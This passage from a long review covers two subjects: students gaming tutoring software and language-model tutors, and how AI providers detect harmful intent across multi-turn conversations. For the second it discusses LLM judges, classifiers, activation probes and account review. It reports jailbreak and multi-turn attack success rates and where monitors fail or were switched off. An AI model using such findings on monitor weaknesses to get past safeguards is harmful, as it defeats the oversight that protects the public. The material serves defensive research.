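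Students also got more problems right after the change, but the redesign may not be the reason. In mathematics, correct answers on the first set of problems for a topic rose from 60% to 66%, even though the reminder and the compulsory video come only after a student has done badly on that set. Students also spent less time on each problem in the first set (91 seconds, down from 99), which suggests that knowing further attempts were limited did not make them take more care. On the second set, which followed the reminder, time per problem rose from 80 to 117 seconds.

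The study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two fortnights could have raised the scores. Part of the larger improvement among students who had gamed in the first period is also to be expected, because students picked out for a bad fortnight tend to look better in the next. The students took no separate test of what they had learned.

### Would gamers learn more from a different kind of lesson?

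Vanacore and colleagues had much better data, from a randomised trial with an independent test of algebra. The trial covered 1,976 seventh-grade students in ten American schools, who spent nine half-hour sessions on one of four programs:

- Immediate help (402 students): ordinary ASSISTments problems with hints on request and instant marking.
- Delayed help (385): the same problems, but with one answer allowed on each and no marking or hints until the end of the set.
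- From Here to There! (817): a game-like program in which students drag symbols around to turn one expression into another.
- DragonBox (372): a puzzle game in which students free a dragon from a box, which amounts to solving an equation for x.

Delayed help removes the means of gaming, because students have no feedback to exploit until the set is over. The researchers wanted to know whether this helped the students who would otherwise have gamed. But they could see gaming only in the immediate-help group, because the other programs didn't let students game in the same way.

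They dealt with this by treating the tendency to game as something each student brought to the trial, whichever program that student then got. The method is called fully latent principal stratification, and it has three steps. First, the 13-pattern detector checked 89,960 clips from the immediate-help group and flagged 4.6% of them. From these flags and from what was known about each student beforehand, such as state test scores and anxiety about mathematics, the researchers estimated each student's propensity to game, α. Secondly, they used the same background information to estimate α for students in the other three groups, with random variation to reflect what they couldn't know. Thirdly, they estimated how the effect of each program changed with α:

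effect of a program = β₁ + β₃α

β₁ is the effect on a student with an average propensity (α = 0), and β₃ is the change in that effect for each unit of α. A student with α = 1 has about 2.7 times the average odds of a flag on the same problem. Only about 5% of students were above that level. The effects below are relative to immediate help, in standard deviations of the final test score.

| Propensity to game | Delayed help | From Here to There! | DragonBox |
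|---|---|---|---|
| Low (α = −1) | −0.20 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Average (α = 0) | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| High (α = 1) | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| β₁ + β₃α | −0.10 + 0.10α | 0.01 − 0.08α | 0.08 + 0.04α |

Delaying help harmed the average student, and the estimated harm disappears only at a propensity to game (α) that 95% of students don't reach. The delay narrowed the gap between gamers and other students, but only because the others did worse. Imposing it on a whole class would therefore harm nearly everybody and might help one student in twenty. Even that benefit is uncertain, because there is a 90% probability that the effect of delay improves at all as α rises.

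The two games had opposite patterns, although both let students manipulate equations and replay problems. DragonBox probably helped students however prone they were to gaming the system. From Here to There! probably suited students prone to gaming the system less well than others, perhaps because its goals are abstract and students have to work out how it rates their solutions. An earlier trial by Richey and colleagues found less gaming and more learning with a gamified program. So adding game features doesn't always help, and the details of the game seem to matter more.

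The apparent difference between gamers and other students in this analysis may be a difference between weak and strong students. Low state test scores were among the strongest predictors of α, and in the model each program's effect can vary with α but not with those scores. Consistent with this explanation, From Here to There! helped most where pre-test scores were highest.

### When students have a reason to beat the detector

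Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding instant help from a student only while that student is gaming the tutor. If the detector is right, this would avoid delaying help for the whole class. It would also give students a reason to avoid being flagged.

In 2005, a year before they published the Scooter experiment, Baker and colleagues warned that a detector "will quickly become ineffective" if the tutor's response gives students an incentive to learn how to game it. A student who finds out what the detector counts as a guess can change that one behavior and keep guessing. The log then looks like that of a student working honestly, and the tutor can no longer identify the students who most need help. Baker and colleagues advised responding in a way that makes proper use of the software the student's best choice. Giving students credit for stopping at the first hint, as MATHia does, fits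 this advice well, unlike withholding help from flagged students.

None of these trials directly tested the warning by checking whether a detector became less accurate once students knew it had consequences. But students in the 2005 study had taught each other new ways to game, so a classroom detector has to work even on methods that only the most inventive student would discover.

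## How do students exploit tutors built on language models?

A tutor built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, usually has no hint button to click through. Students type in their own words, so those who want the answer without the work have to ask for it. They can ask in several ways that each resemble an honest request. The examples below are invented and use the earlier taxi problem, where a ride costs $4 plus $3 per mile.

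| Move | Student avoiding the work | Honest student |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | "What's the answer for 10 miles?" | "What's the answer for 10 miles? I got 34 and want to check." |
| Feigning confusion | "I don't get it", sent without reading the hint | "I don't get it", sent after puzzling over the hint |
| Claiming to have tried | "I've tried everything", before trying anything | "I've tried everything", after a page of failed attempts |
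| Pasting in the task | The text of the problem and nothing else | The text of the problem and "Which part comes first?" |

Honest students who ask for the answer outright or paste in the task often add something that shows their own thinking. But "I don't get it" and "I've tried everything" read the same whether the student is honest or gaming the tutor, and only what happened before the message distinguishes the two. Researchers have mostly counted direct requests for answers. There seem to be no counts of how often students feign confusion or invent an attempt, which would be hard to tell from a transcript alone.

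### An open chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

The best-known experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They ran the trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, assigning about fifty mathematics classes to three groups, largely at random. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

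One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had an open chatbot, which was told to help with the problem and follow the student's requests. A third group had the same model, but this version was given the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. It was told to ask for the student's work first and to give hints but never the full solution. In the table, the scores for the two chatbot groups are the textbook group's averages plus the estimated effects.

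| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the open chatbot did much better in practice than the textbook group but scored 5.4 points (17%) lower on the exam, with a margin of error from about 1 to about 10 points lower. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores but made little difference to exam scores, so practice scores with a tutor were a poor measure of what students had learned.

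Students' most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues called a conversation superficial if the student asked for the answer or merely repeated the question, even once. Most conversations with the open chatbot were superficial by this standard, compared with far fewer of those with the hint-giving tutor. The standard is strict, since a conversation counts as superficial even if the student worked for ten minutes before giving up and asking for the answer.

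The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in willingness to give answers. When the researchers sent the open chatbot the most common message ten times for each of 57 problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The chatbot's errors of logic lowered students' practice scores on the affected problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. This is evidence against wrong answers having caused the poor exam results, and the researchers concluded that students were copying answers without taking them in. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, which would remove one source of harm but make copying more rewarding.

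### Later trials depend on how students use the chatbot

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot improved learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

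The task may explain much of the difference from the Turkish result. These students had to understand a text. Of those with access to the chatbot, 56% asked it to explain concepts and 29% had it draft responses. The Turkish students worked on problems that each had a single right answer, which they could copy.

Contractor and Reyes also used the chat logs to sort the AI users by how they used it. Those who had the AI do the work handed in better essays in the first session, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. This fits the idea that gaming harms learning, but the students chose how to use the chatbot, and this group was just 9% of AI users, or at most about ten people if half of the 211 students had access.

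Students can also use a chatbot to game a conventional tutor. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study times and weaker knowledge on ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. The study uses aggregated platform logs, so it is weaker evidence about individual students than a randomised trial would be.

### What study modes do when a student insists

Providers now offer modes that resemble the hint-giving tutor. OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode. Both ask guiding questions instead of giving direct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*. Study mode began as a set of written instructions to the model, and OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

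A student who asks ChatGPT's study mode outright for an answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the mode may sometimes give a direct answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. At the launch, an OpenAI representative told Ars Technica that it would eventually do so if a student kept asking. Much like a bottom-out hint, this helps students who are stuck but also lets those who aren't get the answer by asking repeatedly.

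Most students can also turn the mode off, although parents can schedule it for linked teenage accounts and some universities and schools can require it. Many students turn off restrictions when they can. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a teaching assistant with a "See Solution" button that switched off its restrictions. Half of the 885 students used the button on at least one problem, and 14% used it on all three.

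OpenAI has run one randomised study of how study mode affects learning, with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary web resources without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI described these results as early and was still analysing the data.

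The study had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so its results can suggest that study mode is better than searching the web, but not that withholding answers helps, which Bastani and colleagues tested.

Withholding answers can also frustrate students who need them. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that uses a second model to check its replies. To limit this frustration, the second model may require a revision on at most 5% of honest requests and must never block one outright. The designers consider blocking honest students a worse error than giving too much help.

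### How common is answer-seeking?

Estimates of how often students exploit these tutors vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) examined messages to PeteChat, an assistant for a university programming course, before it had restrictions. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) used a language model to label requests from 98 adolescents, with human checks still in progress. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) classified 500 whole conversations from university courses.

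| Setting | What was counted | Share seeking answers |
|---|---|---|
| PeteChat | Messages | 7.0% |
| Adolescents with an AI tutor | Requests, averaged over students | 21.1% |
| Tutors designed to guide students | Conversations | 66.5% |
| Unrestricted assistant | Conversations | 92.0% |

A conversation contains many messages, so a habit that appears in few messages can still appear in most conversations. Rates also depend on how the habit is defined. PeteChat's 7.0% excludes "boundary testing", in which students probed what the system would do. Boundary testing made up another 13.4% of messages, and 22.0% in homework.

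A stricter tutor does not necessarily make students more cooperative. Kobler and colleagues measured how often students rejected guidance. They counted a demand for the answer as 1 and an ignored hint as 0.5, then divided the total by the number of times the tutor tried to guide the student. The same biochemistry students used two tutors in turn. With the first, which gave answers when pressed, students had a resistance score of 0.16. With the second, which insisted on guiding questions until the student showed understanding, they scored 0.33. But the students used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when deadlines and fatigue could also have made them impatient.

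### Can a program recognise it from the text?

Few studies have tested a detector of answer-seeking in chat against human labels, and the most detailed ones are small. *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) used 659 sessions with a tutor for a university mathematics course. Two undergraduates with tutoring experience independently labelled 80 of them for whether the student mainly wanted the answer or wanted to understand. Their agreement on this label was a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.6 usual for gaming in click logs. They also labelled the type of mathematics and how the student responded to guidance.

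A language model then applied the same labels, while AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote its instructions to reduce its errors. On the sessions used for this rewriting, the best version reached a kappa of 0.93 across all three sets of labels. On sessions held back from the rewriting, the average was 0.78, below the human coders' combined agreement of 0.89. The paper describes the program as matching the human coders, but 0.78 was their agreement on intent alone.

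The rewriting also showed that the two kinds of request can be very similar. One agent added a rule that "prove this" signals a wish to understand, since a proof requires understanding. The program then classified a student who wanted the proof done for them the same way, and its kappa fell. A later version treated "I don't know where to start" as engagement with the problem, but treated "I don't know, can you just explain it?" as a demand for more direct help because it contained the word "just".

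The human coders consistently treated confusion as engagement, and the program learned to do the same. This protects honest students, but the program also labels feigned confusion as engagement. Of the program's remaining errors, 38% were in sessions that people also found ambiguous, and 22% were in sessions where the student's aim changed partway through.

Kobler and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with a human rater much more often when it judged each exchange separately than when it judged a conversation as a whole. Judging turn by turn, it put 72% of 248 conversations in the same category as the human rater (answer-seeking, mixed or exploratory). Judging whole conversations, it matched the rater on only 19%, fewer than random choice among three categories would give. Its whole-conversation scores still correlated with the human ratings at 0.47, so the cut-offs between categories were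 probably part of the problem. Two human raters, both authors of the paper, agreed on the category for 59% of the 100 conversations they both rated.

A related detector, meant to spot students bringing in homework, failed on a tool built for practising past exam questions. It flagged 72% of conversations, but human raters found substantial dependence on assignments in only 7%. Even if it caught all of those, about nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The students were using the tool as its designers intended, so their messages looked like exam questions.

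Both studies measure agreement with people who read the same transcripts, so they don't show whether the flagged students learn less. That question was also a problem for the older detectors. OpenAI is also building classifiers for student chats, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures.

Asking students how they plan to use a tutor doesn't reliably show how they will use it. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 students stated beforehand how they meant to use an AI tutor. Their intentions matched the kind of help they then sought 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. The students may not have been lying, since people often change their approach once a problem proves hard.

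### Do speed and repetition still help?

Some of the old signs of gaming, such as a long run of help requests, no longer mean the same thing. In the Turkish experiment, students sent fewer messages per problem to the open chatbot than to the hint-giving tutor, probably because the chatbot's first reply already contained an answer to copy. A detector that counted requests would have wrongly flagged the students using the hint-giving tutor instead of those using the open chatbot.

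What a student does between messages is more informative. Barron and colleagues point out that two students may send identical questions, one after spending five minutes fixing a program and the other straight after the last reply. They recorded typing, test runs, pauses and chat messages from 480 students in introductory programming courses. A model used measures of this activity to predict whether a student's next question would show "guided" or "dependent" help-seeking, with an AUC of 0.717. The prediction is useful because it is available before the student asks the question, but given one question of each kind, the model would still rank them wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

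Pauses remain hard to interpret. In six sessions where students reported what they had been doing, the automatic labels matched their reports almost perfectly for writing code (kappa 0.98) but poorly for reading it over (kappa 0.32).

Barron and colleagues also gave the tutor this record of activity so it could adapt its replies. Students had done no independent work in 50.0% of the gaps between questions, and this share fell to 20.7%. The comparison was preliminary, and more activity in the editor doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

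## How do AI assistants infer harmful intent over many turns?

Like tutors, general-purpose assistants often have to judge a message by what came before it. A program that scores each message separately would miss the pattern in the earlier example of the address records, the letting agent and the school hours. Lowering the program's threshold for flagging messages wouldn't help, because it would then flag every parent who asks about school hours.

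*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about picture stories whose panels look harmless separately but convey a hateful message together. It advises providers to keep the user's requests in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new image.

Giving a detector more text to read is not enough. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) took detectors trained on single prompts and tested them on a "mostly balanced" set of 2,400 conversations. When given whole conversations, the paper's own detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.704. If about half the conversations were harmful, flagging all of them would score 0.67. The detector could read only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so it never read the longer conversations in full.

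### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how evidence from several messages should combine. It uses odds, meaning the probability that the user is seeking harmful help divided by the probability that the user isn't. Each message has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how probable that message is from a harmful user divided by how probable it is from anybody else. In the simplest case:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

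Suppose that one user in 10,000 is seeking harmful help, and that someone writes four messages, each of which a harmful user is five times as likely to write as other users are.

| Messages so far | Odds | Probability that the user is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5 : 9,999 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 25 : 9,999 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 125 : 9,999 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 625 : 9,999 | 5.9% |

The four messages multiply the odds of harmful intent by 625, but there is still a 94% chance that the user is harmless. It would take six such messages to make harmful intent more likely than not. A message that harmless users are five times more likely to send would cancel out one of the four.

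Even 6% is probably too high, because the sum treats each message as fresh evidence. (The naive Bayes method in Paquette's hybrid gaming detectors makes the same assumption.) People's questions follow from one another. A lawyer who has to deliver court papers may ask about address records, and a lawyer who has asked that is quite likely to ask about letting agents next. The correct ratio for a later message therefore compares harmful and harmless users who have already written the earlier ones:

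LR₂ = P(message 2 | message 1, harmful) ÷ P(message 2 | message 1, harmless)

If 50% of harmful users and 40% of harmless ones would ask the second question after the first, the second question's ratio is 1.25, not 5. If the third and fourth messages also have a ratio of 1.25, the combined ratio is 5 × 1.25³, or about 9.8, and the probability is 0.1%, about one-sixtieth of what the simple sum gave.

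This error is most likely to matter in long expert conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) warns that a sustained technical discussion can superficially resemble malicious planning, especially if the monitor must classify the conversation before it is complete.

Multiplying the separate ratios of related messages can also understate the evidence. For example, questions about addresses and school hours are more suspicious once a user has mentioned a former partner who cut off contact than they are on their own. A good monitor therefore has to judge each message in light of the earlier ones. Developers have mostly used language models or trained programs for this instead of calculating ratios.

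### Four designs

| Design | What it reads | When it decides | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | The text so far and a written policy | Before or after each reply | A call to another large model every turn |
| Trained classifier | The text so far | At each turn, or while the assistant is writing | A smaller model running beside the assistant |
| Activation probe | Numbers that the assistant computes internally | At every token (a word or part of one) | Very little computing, but some engineering |
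| Account review | Many conversations from one account | Afterwards | Stored records and investigators' time |

A language model is the easiest judge to set up, because developers can change what it detects by rewriting its instructions. It needs more computation as the conversation grows. If it reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text over 20 turns of equal length, though providers can avoid much of this work by storing earlier computations.

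Judging a user's intent in this way has had modest results. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter GPT-4.1 mini's input for malicious intent. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards.) Across four sets of harmful requests, an automated attacker working over several turns succeeded 91% of the time without the filter and 66% with it. With a filter that checked the assistant's replies instead, the success rate was 15%. That filter was more elaborate, using three language-model agents, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, harm in a finished answer is probably easier to recognise than the motive behind a question.

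A trained classifier learns from labelled transcripts instead of following written instructions. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates risk after each turn, based on everything said so far. Of two equally accurate classifiers, the better one detects harmful conversations at an earlier turn.

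Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier also needs to read requests and replies together. Their older system had separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the assistant's reply, and attackers could get replies that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. The researchers replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which checks the reply in its full context as the assistant writes it. Hired attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one.

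That is about half the old rate, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses, with roughly a one in five chance of turning up two or fewer by luck. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude. The case for reading both sides together is still convincing, because some replies can't be understood without the request.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, which had already added 23% to the computing needed for the assistant. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a smaller first step, a classifier that used less computing, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the more accurate one.

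### Reading the assistant's internal activations

A probe needs even less computation. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. A probe is a small program that turns these numbers into a risk score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. As *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, the assistant already computes the activations to do its own work, so the probe can reuse them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better performance than language-model judges at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

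*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that carries information forward from earlier messages. It monitors Reflection AI's model Beam for misuse in hacking. At every token, the probe updates a running summary of 128 numbers and calculates a new score from it. The summary serves roughly the same purpose as the running odds in the table above, except that the probe learns from examples how much each new piece of text should change it.

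The researchers set the probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. In new conversations, the probe flagged 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model acting as judge, flagged 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on over a million passages labelled the same way as the test passages. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

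An alarm is most useful before the assistant has given any harmful help. Of the 2,828 test conversations with harmful content, the probe first raised an alarm:

- before the first harmful passage in 10%
- during that passage in 56%
- after it in 28%
- never in 6%.

The probe also flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless conversations. One explanation is that its running summary keeps the score high after a user returns to an innocent subject. But Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these passages and thought many contained harm that the labels had missed.

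A probe that needs little computation can still slow a system down. With 64 people using Beam at once, a probe that shared its chips reduced the system's text output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own chip lowered the loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

A probe also works only on the model it was built for, and it needs access to that model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that monitors that read text are easier to reuse with other models. A company that updates its assistant would need to retest its probe, because a change in the activations could cause the same kind of detector rot as a change to a tutor's hints.

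### Reviewing an account

Some evidence appears only across several conversations, sometimes weeks later. Account review can use that evidence, but it usually comes too late to stop the first harmful reply. Its main tools are warnings, suspensions and bans.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must make most of these decisions. Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for use in a region it doesn't support, so the total isn't a count of people with harmful aims.

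Human investigators study far fewer cases, but in depth. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), they can no longer reliably tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication. The report describes a politically motivated hacker, criminals out for money and a state spy who each attacked many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. AI has changed how investigators should interpret sophistication, much as new hint rules changed how a tutor's logs should be interpreted.

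### What the laboratories have deployed

The large companies combine several of these designs. Anthropic currently uses a linear probe to check every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that a flag from the first stage leads to closer checking instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system uses a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. If the old system's overhead was still 23%, the new one adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the assistant.

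The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also uses probes as a first stage. OpenAI has published work on probes too. According to a comparison by Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI train their probes on labels for single turns, while Google uses labels for whole conversations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists monitoring among the company's safeguards against misuse by users and misbehaviour by its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models.

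Live monitors and later reviews also support each other. The August 2026 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, archived at ConductAtlas, commits the company to regularly updating its classifiers with data from after-the-fact monitoring.

None of this helps where the monitor is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access.

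### TRACE: weighing two explanations before each reply

A monitor can also be part of the assistant. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained an assistant to write a private assessment of the conversation before each reply. The assessment has four steps:

1. List any signs of manipulation, from a fixed set of 11 that includes emotional pressure and gradual escalation.
2. Make the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is not, and score the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
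3. Place the conversation on a five-point scale.
4. Choose how to respond.

| Score | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm | Answer in general terms only |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

A conversation moves from 2 to 3 when the pattern of messages points towards harm more clearly than any one message does. It moves from 3 to 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would itself be harmful. The move to 4 depends mostly on the answer, rather than on the user's intent as the move to 3 does, so the assistant can still give a harmless answer to a user it strongly suspects. This makes a mistaken suspicion less harmful.

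Miah and colleagues kept the two plausibility scores separate because a single ratio would lose information. The ratio is 1 whether the scores are 8 and 8, with good evidence for both explanations, or 2 and 2, with little evidence for either. But the scores aren't probabilities, and they don't account for how rare harmful users are, so a conversation that scores 8 for the harmful explanation and 4 for the harmless one could still be much more likely to come from a harmless user.

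The training data included 4,000 conversations in which automated attackers pursued harmful goals with other language models. The researchers also took 2,400 conversations on ordinary subjects from public collections. For the "sensitive but benign" category, they started with 600 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and had a language model invent up to three earlier exchanges for each.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the labels. It reassessed the adversarial conversations at every user turn, so the assistant could learn how the score should change as a conversation develops. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first to imitate these assessments and then with rewards. The penalty for scoring a conversation one point too low was twice the penalty for scoring it one point too high (−0.4 against −0.2), which reflects a judgement that missing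 an attack is worse than suspecting a harmless user.

Two graduate students independently assessed 200 samples to check the labels. On the five-point scale, they agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.90 and with Claude at 0.86 and 0.84. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement, so these values aren't comparable with the usual kappa of 0.6 for gaming labels.

The sample was probably also easy to judge. It contained 125 attacks and 75 harmless conversations, the same ratio as the 4,000 attacks to the 2,400 ordinary conversations. This suggests that the students saw few or no "sensitive but benign" conversations, which are the hardest to tell from attacks.

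The researchers tested the assistant with seven kinds of automated multi-turn attack on 120 harmful goals held out of training. They had used five of the attacks to generate the training conversations, and the other two were new. The table compares TRACE with the same model without the defense and with STAIR, the strongest competing method, which reasons about safety but was trained only on single prompts. The first two rows are averages calculated from the results for each attack.

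| | Undefended | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the five familiar kinds of attack | 79.0% | 35.2% | 12.5% |
| Success of the two new kinds | 64.6% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Success of all seven | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Sensitive but harmless prompts answered fully | 93.0% | 53.1% | 93.3% |

Nearly all of TRACE's lead in stopping attacks came from the kinds of attack it had trained on. Against new kinds, it did about as well as STAIR. Its clearer advantage is that it answered as many harmless prompts as the undefended model, whereas STAIR refused or gave weaker answers to nearly half of them. The same training also reduced average attack success on a second small model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

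TRACE also appears to use evidence as it accumulates. During attacks, it answered fully on 97% of first turns and declined on 76% of seventh turns. Its private assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 in attacks, which adds to the user's wait and the provider's costs.

The harmless prompts in the last row of the table are single messages, so they can't show how TRACE treats a long conversation on a sensitive subject. In a crime novelist's conversation, for example, each new question might add to the suspicion.

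### Who decides what the user intended?

Every result above depends on labels, and most of the attacks come from programs. Researchers know that a simulated attacker has a harmful goal because they gave it one. But it may write quite differently from a person with the same goal, and a monitor can learn to detect that style instead of the intent.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two inexpensive text classifiers on 500 simulated conversations that escalated over five turns according to a template. One flagged every conversation, typically by the second turn, because it recognised the template's wording. The other caught 96%, but it would have missed 71% if the conversations had ended one turn earlier, before the openly harmful request. Neither result shows that a classifier can recognise a developing plan.

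TRACE could have a milder form of this problem, since its attacks came from programs and most of its harmless conversations came from elsewhere. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on both simulated attacks and conversations from real deployment, and it did worse on the real ones. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 92.1% of the harmful simulated conversations but only 72.7% of the harmful ones from deployment.

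For real conversations, a language model now often infers the intent from the text. Alfano and colleagues' judge model answered a fixed series of policy questions about each passage. When it was uncertain, it followed several lines of reasoning and labelled the passage only if they all led to the same verdict. This makes the labels more consistent, but the researchers left unlabelled passages out of the test, so the reported 93.1% excludes the passages the judge found most ambiguous. The figure also measures agreement with the same judge that provided the probe's training labels.

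Datasets also differ in whether they label all attempts to get harmful help or only the successful ones. A user who seeks harmful help and is refused counts as a positive case only in datasets that label attempts. A monitor trained on labels of success partly learns to predict when assistants fail, which is a poor guide to what users want.

The size of the labelled unit also affects how well a detector locates misuse. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per passage or one per conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests, while those trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. Conversation labels gave slightly better results for identifying harmful conversations (0.96 against 0.95). The first gaming detector, which had labels only for whole students, was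 similarly limited in locating when students gamed.

Human raters read the same transcript as the model, so agreement between them doesn't establish the user's motive, just as it doesn't with text replays. TRACE's two student raters, for example, would give the same score to a worried parent and a stalker who wrote the same messages.

Evidence from outside the conversation can reveal more about a user's motive. Investigators may find that a user was working with stolen credentials, and a banned user can explain their actions in an appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. But a user with harmful aims can invent an explanation, and many harmless users may never appeal. Investigations and appeals also start mostly with accounts that were already flagged, so they can correct some false alarms but reveal little about the harmful users the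 monitors missed.

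## How often is suspicion wrong, and who pays for the errors?

When real cases are rare, a detector can be right about nearly everybody and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false flags than correct ones. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Gaming detector | Conversation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,000 clips | 1,000,000 conversations |
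| Real cases | 50 (5%) | 100 (1 in 10,000) |
| Real cases flagged | 35 (70%) | 90 (90%) |
| Other cases flagged | 95 (10% of 950) | 9,999 (1% of 999,900) |
| Precision | 35 ÷ 130 = 27% | 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9% |

In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of real cases flagged and f the share of other cases flagged:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The monitor catches a larger share of real cases than the gaming detector, and its false-positive rate is a tenth as high, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Even if it caught every harmful conversation, only 1.0% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

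The 5% rate for gaming is close to the rates in both sets of logs that Levin and colleagues compared. The one in 10,000 figure is only an assumption, and a company can't work out the true figure by counting flags, because this monitor flags about 1% of conversations and would flag about as many even if no user meant any harm.

### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent conversation of 20 turns at least once is:

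1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

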